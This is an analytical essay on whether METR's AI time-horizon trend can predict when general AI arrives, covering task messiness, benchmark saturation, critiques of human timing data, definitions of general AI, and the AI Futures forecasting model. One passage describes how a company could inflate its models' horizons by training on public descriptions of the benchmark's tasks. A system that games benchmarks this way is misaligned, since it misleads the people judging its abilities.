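The evidence for similar slopes is also thin in the fields that matter most. METR had hardly any data on fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. People may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks mostly don't test. Self-driving improved much more slowly than the rest. At 20 months per doubling, the seven doublings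 in the worked example would take almost 12 years instead of 2.3. Driving may not be necessary for general AI, but if any necessary ability improves that slowly, the date predicted from the software trend will be too early.

Computer use, at least, seems to be catching up. When Epoch AI published *Where is my ten minute AGI*, the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, while people scored about 73%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. That score is self-reported and not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But the newer tasks are probably longer, since Astra took about 40 minutes on each, while people needed a median of under two minutes on the original ones.

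### When length doesn't predict difficulty

A time horizon is a useful measure only if longer tasks are harder for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, they may not be. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but o1's success had no significant relation to price. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble those on other software tests, and nobody has explained it. Prices may be a poor guide to hours, since clients also pay for urgency or rare skills. If they are a good guide, longer tasks are not always harder for AI, even within software.

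The time-horizon measure clearly breaks down for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which means little. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video, so the model has no more chances to go wrong.

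*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, doubts that time measures difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. One commenter replied that a measure can predict well without any theory behind it. Another tentatively judged that METR's comparison across domains doubles the odds that the approach works generally, which would move someone from even odds to 67% confidence. Premise 3 requires more than that, because the approach could work in every domain METR examined and still miss an ability that general AI needs.

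### Messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program scores them, no other people are involved, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment doesn't change while the model thinks. To see how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation is novel or a resource can run out. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15.

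*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that each extra factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. If that pattern held, the success rate would be nearly 50 points lower on the tidiest kind of research paper than on an average METR task, but METR had no tasks in that range to test this. The effect may also be exaggerated, since METR chose the factors partly because they make tasks hard for current models.

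Messiness didn't noticeably affect how fast success rates rose. On tasks of less than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence against a plateau on moderately messy tasks, but much weaker evidence about work messier than anything in the set.

METR has also asked people to judge AI's work. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. It passed all the automated tests in 38% of attempts, but when METR reviewed 15 of its solutions, none was ready to use. Even the solutions that passed the tests typically lacked proper tests or documentation, and they needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work, on jobs that took the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

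METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison by having four maintainers of such projects review 296 solutions by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that had passed the automated tests.

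Here too, the difference in level is clearer than any difference in the rate of increase. The share of solutions that maintainers approved rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among record-setting models alone, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Unlike a human developer, the models had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

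### Training on what tests can check

If a program can grade a task, the task is easy to use both as a test and for reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Companies therefore train models on the same kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even if they never use the test questions. The METR author sees no easy way around this. A gradable test that didn't overstate real-world performance at all would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

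*The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls a problem "benchmarkable" when someone already knows exactly what would count as a solution. Often they also know how to measure partial progress. But much of the most important work includes finding out what would count as a solution. According to the essay, AI is likely to be good at tasks roughly to the extent that they are benchmarkable. If so, every benchmark overstates AI's general ability.

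Narrow training could raise a score further. *How to game the METR plot* points out that anyone can read descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks. Few tasks lasted several hours, and many of those were cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its models' time horizons by training on such contests. The post doesn't show that any company has done so.

Becker suggests a way to separate general from targeted progress. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge and varied body of text, improves most abilities together. Later training adds progress in fields the company chooses. He informally puts the general pace at one doubling every six months. At that pace, the seven doublings in the worked example would take 3.5 years instead of 2.3. Companies can move their effort to the neglected fields once software and AI research pay less. How well they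 can do so depends partly on whether AI models can reliably grade work that ordinary programs can't.

### "Against the METR graph"

Nathan Witkin, the harshest critic of METR's measure, rejects its slope as well as its level. In *Against the METR graph*, he argues that the study's flaws compound so unpredictably that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from it. METR didn't comment before the essay appeared, but it has written about many of the same flaws.

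Witkin thinks the headline result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks. That can't be true of tasks under an hour, because METR reports that success on the messier half of those rose by 40 points, but it may be true of longer ones. He also suspects that models have seen some of the tasks in training. Of the 35 task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions and ten more had public questions. But removing METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which is less than one doubling and equals about three months of progress at the recent pace.

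Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. METR used roughly three successful attempts per task, recruited people mostly through its staff's contacts, and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. Witkin thinks this pay scheme encouraged them to work slowly. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that contractors could also earn more by giving up early and moving on to another task. Because METR counted only the successful attempts, this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

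METR itself found that, on jobs from its own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. The maintainers needed under five minutes, a contractor needed 93, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. A five-hour horizon may therefore correspond to an hour or less of an experienced employee's time.

If every task time were off by the same factor, the slope would not change. But Witkin argues that the factor probably grows with task length, because experts can save a lot of time on a long task but hardly any on a very short one. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. As a rough calculation, suppose experts are ten times faster on the longest tasks, no faster on the shortest, and in between on the rest. The range then shrinks to a factor of 1,000, so the same progress covers three tenfold steps instead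 of four. A four-month doubling time becomes 5.3 months, and the seven doublings take 3.1 years. This would be a substantial delay, but the trend would remain exponential.

The little evidence that exists suggests that contractors' times overstate the length of short tasks more than long ones. On METR's own code, contractors were 14 to 19 times slower than maintainers on three five-minute jobs, but only about 5.5 times slower on a 20-minute job. METR also timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes. Contractors took about eight times as long as the estimates for an engineer who knew the code on the easiest tasks, but only 10% longer on tasks of one to four hours. If this pattern holds, horizons measured in experts' hours have grown faster than METR's chart shows. Ten tasks are too few to settle the matter, but they show that correcting the human times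 would not necessarily slow the trend.

Witkin's criticisms are strongest against reading the hours on the chart literally, but they don't show that the rise is an illusion. One of his readers suggested turning the criticisms into testable predictions, such as how long a different group of people would take.

### When hard benchmarks fall

Researchers also try to test generality directly, by building benchmarks around abilities that AI seems to lack. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model has to explore each game, work out its rules, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. The next models did no better, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September,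 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Part of the rise also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the other preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% in the official test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings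 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI then tripled the score by changing two settings without changing the model. The low score was partly due to the model's lack of memory during the test, not a lack of ability.

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from three companies above 97%, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. Those scores may come from the more generous harness, so they can't be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Scores in mathematics also neared the maximum. In September, Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, saturated. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, compared with about 5% for the best model when the set launched in July 2025.

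A perfect score is strong evidence of general ability only if a narrower system couldn't achieve it. Scores on a new kind of test are better evidence if companies haven't had time to prepare for it, and early results on ARC-AGI-3 count against generality. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier sets of static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at one kind of puzzle evidently carries over poorly to another. However, the leading companies closed that gap within months, and anyone who thinks their models are narrow has to explain why they master new tests so quickly.

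### From code to finished software

If AI's ability were general, gains on tests should turn into finished work. So far, much of the gain has not. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Anthropic's figures show that code per person rose eightfold, while the pace of model improvement less than doubled.

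Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code is a third of the work that goes into a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times faster, while everything else, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 79% of the original time, so a team can release 27% more software.

One would expect this from a system that is very good at one part of a job. A system with general ability would speed up the other two-thirds as well, unless people chose not to let it. They might, because companies take time to reorganise and may want humans to approve each release. The gap between code and releases is reasonable evidence that AI didn't yet have general ability when the data were collected, but it doesn't show how far away general ability is.

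### Is an ability missing?

Some critics think that no amount of progress on current measures will lead to general AI, because today's systems lack something essential. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that in September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that Astra was general AI. Physical tasks support the critics' view, because a system that can do hours of software work but only two minutes of coffee-making has not learned about the world the way people do.

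Sceptics are usually told that earlier gaps have closed. In spring 2025, they pointed to ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles people found easy while leading models scored below 5%. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%. One of Witkin's readers recalled that Marcus had expected the exponential trend not to extend beyond software. The reader thought METR's comparison across domains had probably proved Marcus wrong.

These successes weaken the claim that any particular gap is permanent. They don't show that every gap will close, because people notice the gaps that have closed and can test only for gaps they have thought of. Every example above also involves a task with a checkable answer. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for choosing a worthwhile research question or for running an organisation over several years.

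The trend line does little to predict when AI will gain an ability it lacks, because a score near zero has no useful doubling time. Someone who extended the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the spring of 2026 would have drawn a flat line and been wrong within months. Scores for another ability could look just as flat at first and stay near zero for decades.

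## How high must the line rise to reach general AI?

Even if the trend continues and the measure tracks general ability, a forecaster can't calculate a date without premise 4, which puts general AI at a known height on the measure. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* objects that nobody knows this height. The page is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone. The page accepts that people can often correctly extend a steady line for another year or two. But they usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given height, and the line alone doesn't show that.

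The page's example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. A forecaster could project future perplexity, but people had to run a model to find out how well it played chess, because nobody could work that out from its perplexity.

Time horizons are better than perplexity in this respect, because most people have a rough idea of what a month's work is. But general AI isn't usually defined in hours, so every forecast based on time horizons depends on a guess about what time horizon would correspond to general AI.

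### Definitions of general AI

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks separate questions about "weakly general AI" and general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, has its own definition. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, prefers to forecast a series of narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of them, the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI.

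| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a language test and a school maths exam, and learn an old video game quickly |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
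| AI Futures, automated coder | Be so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software |
| AI Futures, top-expert-dominating AI | Match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These definitions require different abilities, so they can't be ordered by height on one line. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be unable to do most office jobs. Another could outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant but fail to meet the Metaculus definition because it can't assemble the car.

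The automated coder is much narrower than general AI, because it replaces one occupation at one kind of company. Eli Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures forecasts, said on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they chose it because coding is a large part of AI research, and AI could improve very quickly once it automates that research. A forecaster who accepts this needs to know only the height at which AI can start doing the remaining research toward general AI, which is lower than the height of general AI.

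People disagree about that lower height too. In its original paper, METR expected substantial automation of AI research at horizons of tens of hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that progress might start to speed up substantially at a horizon of one month. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours and METR's figure of a 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers don't settle which forecast was closer, because neither METR nor Greenblatt said how much speed-up would count as substantial.

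### From a month of work to a century

The next table shows how long a steady trend would take to reach three thresholds that people have proposed for various milestones. It starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the highest value METR then considered reliable.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 4 months a doubling | At 7 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
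| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (Sept 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 125 working years (250,000 hours) | 13.9 | 56 months (Jan 2031) | 98 months (July 2034) |

The highest threshold is 1,500 times the lowest, but on the logarithmic scale the line reaches it just three and a half years later at the faster pace and about six years later at the slower. Starting from Astra's 40 hours in September instead would make each date only one month earlier at the faster pace and five months earlier at the slower.

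Individual forecasters are about as uncertain as the table suggests. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives two estimates of the 80% horizon needed for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could match a company's human programmers even if each were copied 30 times and sped up 30-fold. Lifland's central estimate was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. His colleague Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half, with a range from 16 hours to two working years. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between their central estimates amounts to about two years of progress, and Lifland's range spans four and a half.

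Part of this uncertainty comes from how task length is measured. *Timelines Forecast* put the requirement at six months for real work, timed with the best people and strong incentives, but at 10 years for an extension of METR's tasks, timed in METR's way. Both figures describe the same programming ability, yet they differ 20-fold, which is equivalent to 17 months of progress at the faster pace. Anyone who takes a threshold from one source and a current horizon from another can easily make an error of this size.

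The kind of task matters at least as much. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the 50% horizon in March 2026 was already between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He put this at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

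Greenblatt based this partly on two large software projects that he gave to AI, using a custom set-up to coordinate its work. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. It could write its own tests and revise the program until it passed, so its mistakes rarely ruined the project. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas. He doesn't say what the projects were, so outsiders can't check these figures. But if he is roughly right, AI had passed the one-month threshold on one kind of work by early 2026 without becoming general AI. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify the kind of work as well as the number of hours.

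### How reliable must it be?

The table uses the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same fitted curve gives an 80% success rate. In METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. On that curve, cutting a task to a quarter of its length raises the odds of success about fourfold, from even to 4 to 1.

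If the same pattern held at higher success rates, odds of 99 to 1 would require a task 99 times shorter, so the model's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. With the threshold still at 2,000 hours, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would then add two doublings, or eight months at the faster pace. Requiring 99% would add 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years.

The 99% figure is only an extrapolation, because nobody can measure such horizons yet. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, but its January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. A milder problem with METR's 80% figures is that improving on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80%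 horizon, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable values.

The reliability general AI needs depends on the work. Succeeding on half the attempts may be enough if a person or a program can easily spot the failures and try again. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes do serious damage or are hard to detect. But a 99% success rate on year-long projects would be a strange requirement for general AI, since people don't achieve it either.

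*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* showed that the definition of an 80% horizon affects today's level more than the date. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones, a gap that METR's researchers dispute. If the trend is straight, that 26-fold drop delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by only 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

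### How the AI Futures model gets from a horizon to a date

Extending METR's line to a threshold assumes that the causes of progress will keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures model tries to avoid this assumption by using effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). The original version of the model works in four steps:

1. Plot time horizons against effective compute instead of release dates.
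2. Choose the horizon that an automated coder would need, and extend the curve to find how much effective compute that takes.
3. Project the growth of effective compute, allowing for slower growth in spending and staff and for the help that AI gives to research.
4. Read off the date when effective compute reaches the required amount.

The required horizon in step 2 is a judgment. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months. Learning from a new model is reasonable, but this is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since he had to see the AI before he could say more about the threshold.

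The model's second stage, which covers the period after the automated coder, depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Suppose a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, while the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. If M is greater than β, progress accelerates even without more chips or programmers. The developers estimate M partly by asking researchers how much better the best people at AI companies are than the typical ones. They estimate β from the history of algorithmic progress. Uncertainty in both numbers adds to the uncertainty of a forecast of general AI.

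### Would general AI have an unlimited horizon?

The model's most influential assumption is that time horizons will eventually grow superexponentially. Lifland argues that AI will at some point outperform the best human at essentially every task, however long. Its success rate would then stay close to 100% at every length and never fall to 50%, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so for horizons to become infinite, the doublings must get faster at some point or the trend must jump.

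He also argues that extending tasks by the same factor requires fewer new skills when the tasks are already long. To go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, an AI has to learn many new things. An AI that can finish a 100-year project can already plan, notice its mistakes and change its approach, so it needs few extra skills for a 500-year project. Both steps are fivefold and look the same on METR's chart, but the second should be easier.

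Greenblatt thinks horizons on easily checked software tasks are already growing this way, because an AI that keeps finding and fixing its mistakes can keep working indefinitely. However, Lifland expects AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as AI gets better at long work, and he said this may not be happening yet on METR's tasks.

Whether outperforming people implies an infinite horizon also depends on how METR times its tasks. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that METR uses only the times of people who succeed. Suppose one person in 10,000 can solve a certain kind of problem, and does so in an hour. An AI that solves 30% of such problems is far better than people in general, but METR's method would give it a 50% horizon of less than an hour. Lifland prefers a definition that assumes the person would always finish eventually.

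METR says very long horizons are also hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. METR has no tasks that involve repeated contact with a person, so it can't say which is right.

Even if the argument is sound, general AI might not require an infinite horizon. A system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do only needs to handle projects as long as the ones people take on. The argument also doesn't establish when the doublings will noticeably speed up.

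### The factor that moves the date by two decades

The AI Futures model represents superexponential growth with a single number, d. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much growth in effective compute as the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes D months, then

months for n doublings = D × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even infinitely many doublings take only D ÷ (1 − d) months. The table applies the formula to the three thresholds, assuming that D is four months and the starting horizon is 16 hours.

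| d | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 250,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 months | 16 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 12 months | 21 months | 31 months | 40 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 24 months | 41 months | 80 months |
| 1 (steady doubling) | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months | never |
| 1.05 | 14 months | 32 months | 78 months | never |

If d is low, the threshold hardly matters, because the horizon passes all three within a few months. But the higher the threshold, the more the date depends on d. Thomas Kwa of METR reports that in the full AI Futures model, changing d can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. This spread is wider than the one in the table, probably because late doublings fall in the 2030s, when money, chips and staff grow more slowly in the model.

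The past trend is weak evidence about the value of d. If doubling times fell smoothly from seven months to four over the 14 or so doublings since 2019, d would be about 0.96, but a single change of pace in 2024 would produce the same fall. Lifland says his belief in eventual superexponential growth doesn't depend much on past data. In the original model, he set d at 0.9 because that seemed roughly reasonable. For the newer one, he estimated how hard various increases in horizon would be, without knowing what values of d his estimates implied. He then chose d to match those estimates as closely as he could, while also giving some weight to matching past horizons. He now puts 90% on superexponential growth and 10% on steady or slowing growth.

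Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could build a model that fits the past equally well but has horizons becoming infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuition until people agree on which trend to extend and what its levels mean. He uses METR's trend because he thinks it comes closer to this than anything before it. Readers can see which guesses determine the model's result and substitute their own, which is a fair reason to prefer the model to an unexplained hunch but not to trust the date it produces.

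### Measures with a clearer threshold

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had itself concluded that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the ratio of programmers' speed with AI to their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates the growth of uplift minus 1.

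Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The full model's threshold of 32 would add less than four months, so uncertainty about the threshold matters much less here than it does with time horizons.

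The main problem now is uncertainty about the present level. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4. With his other estimates unchanged, the automated coder is 44 months away at an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months away at an uplift of 4. That 31-month difference is about three quarters of the 42 months it would take to go from a threshold of one month to one of 125 years at a steady doubling time of four months.

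A third version of the model uses the revenue of the leading AI company and a guess about how much it would earn once it had an automated coder. All three versions give similar dates, which the developers find somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three versions, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices.

Kwa removed time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33, and its threshold is AI that can do 99% of the tasks in AI research. He assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of them in January 2026, and that this share follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute.

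The uncertainty here is how fast the share rises. By Kwa's estimates, going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On his S-curve, going from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as that first step. At the 13-fold yearly growth he assumes for the start of 2026, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. His title gives a date of around 2032, but he doesn't put much weight on it because he spent about 15 hours on the project.

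### Useless or only wide?

If general AI corresponds to some finite horizon, not knowing which one widens the forecast but doesn't make it useless. Three of the six dates in the threshold table fall before the end of 2028, and the latest is in mid-2034. Even a threshold as high as all the paid work done in the world in a year (roughly 7 trillion hours) is only 39 doublings away, or 13 years at the faster pace. A forecaster who accepts the other premises can't justify confidence in any particular year, but has good reason to take seriously the possibility of general AI within the next decade. The *If Anyone Builds It* page goes too far in saying that extending the line "doesn't help us".

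But a higher threshold also makes the other premises less reliable. By Lindy's rule, a pace that has held for two to three years has a 63% to 72% chance of lasting the 14 months needed for the lowest threshold, but only a 30% to 39% chance of lasting the 56 months needed for the highest. Tasks of 250,000 hours are also further from anything METR has tested, so there is less evidence that the measure still tracks general ability at that length.

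If only an infinite horizon counts as general AI, the steady trend does very little to determine when it arrives. The trend gives the length of the next doubling, and the rest depends on d, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. If the next doubling takes four months, horizons become infinite after a little over three years when d is 0.9 and after 33 years when d is 0.99.

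## How have forecasts built on AI trends fared?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that general AI will arrive in 2030. But forecasters have also predicted where the trend line would be at earlier dates, some of which have passed. The predictions for those dates test premise 2, that progress will continue at the same rate, and provide little evidence about the other premises.

### METR's line against later models

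METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that AI time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By naively extending that trend, METR expected a one-month time horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also tentatively suggested that horizons had been doubling every three to five months since 2024. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025, using a four-month doubling time for the faster one.

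| Model | Released | Forecast, 7 months a doubling | Forecast, 4 months a doubling | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 h | 2.5 h | 2.3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 h | 4.7 h | 4.8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 h | 7.1 h | 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.0 h | 23 h | about 40 h |

The first two estimates are METR's earliest for those models and use the original tasks. The other two use later sets of tasks, which may partly explain why they exceed both forecasts. The seven-month line was still too low for all four models, by a growing margin, and did not reach a 40-hour horizon until spring 2028. METR's tentative remark about a faster pace was more accurate than its headline result.

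At first, it was hard to tell that the forecast was too low. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the earlier paper, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have given a 2.4-fold rise. The gap of 1.3 doublings was not much larger than the error in a single estimate, and METR still described the growth during 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

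A forecaster who had put a realistic error band around the slow line would have done better. After a year and a half, the random-walk formula gives an 80% band of about 2 doublings either side of the line and a 95% band of about 3.6, assuming six yearly changes to estimate from and the worked example's noise of one doubling a year. Astra was 2.7 doublings above the line, outside the 80% band but inside the 95% band.

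METR's forecast range for when AI will reach a one-month horizon will probably prove too late. Astra's horizon is 40 hours, which is two doublings short of a month of work. If each doubling takes four months, the trend reaches one month in mid-2027. Even at the older, slower pace, it would get there around the end of 2027, well before the range begins in late 2028.

### Raising a forecast and still falling short

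In January 2026 a METR researcher forecast the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. As *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts, Opus 4.5's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. The researcher's central guess was higher, at 24 hours, because the recent pace might be faster than the long-run trend, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. Within weeks this looked too low, and the researcher now guessed more than 100 hours. Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is between the two guesses.

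The accuracy of the same researcher's other forecasts for 2026 has varied widely by measure. The forecast of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index may prove about right, since Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. The researcher also forecast that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $110 billion by December. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

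Anthropic's revenue also grew more slowly than its recent trend implied. Over the five and a half months to May 2026, it grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Wiblin points out that if this growth continued, the company's revenue would equal the whole world's current GDP in early 2028, though he doesn't expect that. At that rate, revenue would have risen from $47 billion a year in May to nearly $100 billion by the end of July. Reuters, citing one source, reported a figure just above $65 billion. Growth was still very fast, but a trend based on a few months, and chosen because it was so steep, did not predict even the next two months well.

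Forecasts of single achievements have also both underestimated and overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades old forecasts that came due that year, marks one of its author's own as false because he underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Another forecaster expected a model as good as OpenAI's o3 to run on a modest amount of memory by the third quarter of 2025. One came out in the fourth quarter, so the forecast was false but close. Grading it only as true or false makes it look worse than it was, which is one reason to prefer numerical forecasts.

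### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. By May, METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The remaining 18 minutes is about an eighth of a doubling, which takes about two weeks at the recent pace and four at the old one.

The forecast could still prove right. In September 80,000 Hours still put the best 80% horizon at roughly three hours, though by then METR's old tasks could barely measure the leading models. But the Institute has also compared the panel's answers with recent results on other benchmarks, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

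This counts in favour of extrapolating the trend, at least over a year or so, because the experts knew the field and still expected too little progress. But benchmarks tend to test the kinds of task that AI companies train on, so an expert could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be about right on how soon AI will do most jobs.

### AI 2027 at three quarters of its pace

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead predicted faster progress than occurred. It described the arrival of superhuman AI in enough detail that its writers, now at the AI Futures Project, could later compare its measurable predictions with events. They first found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

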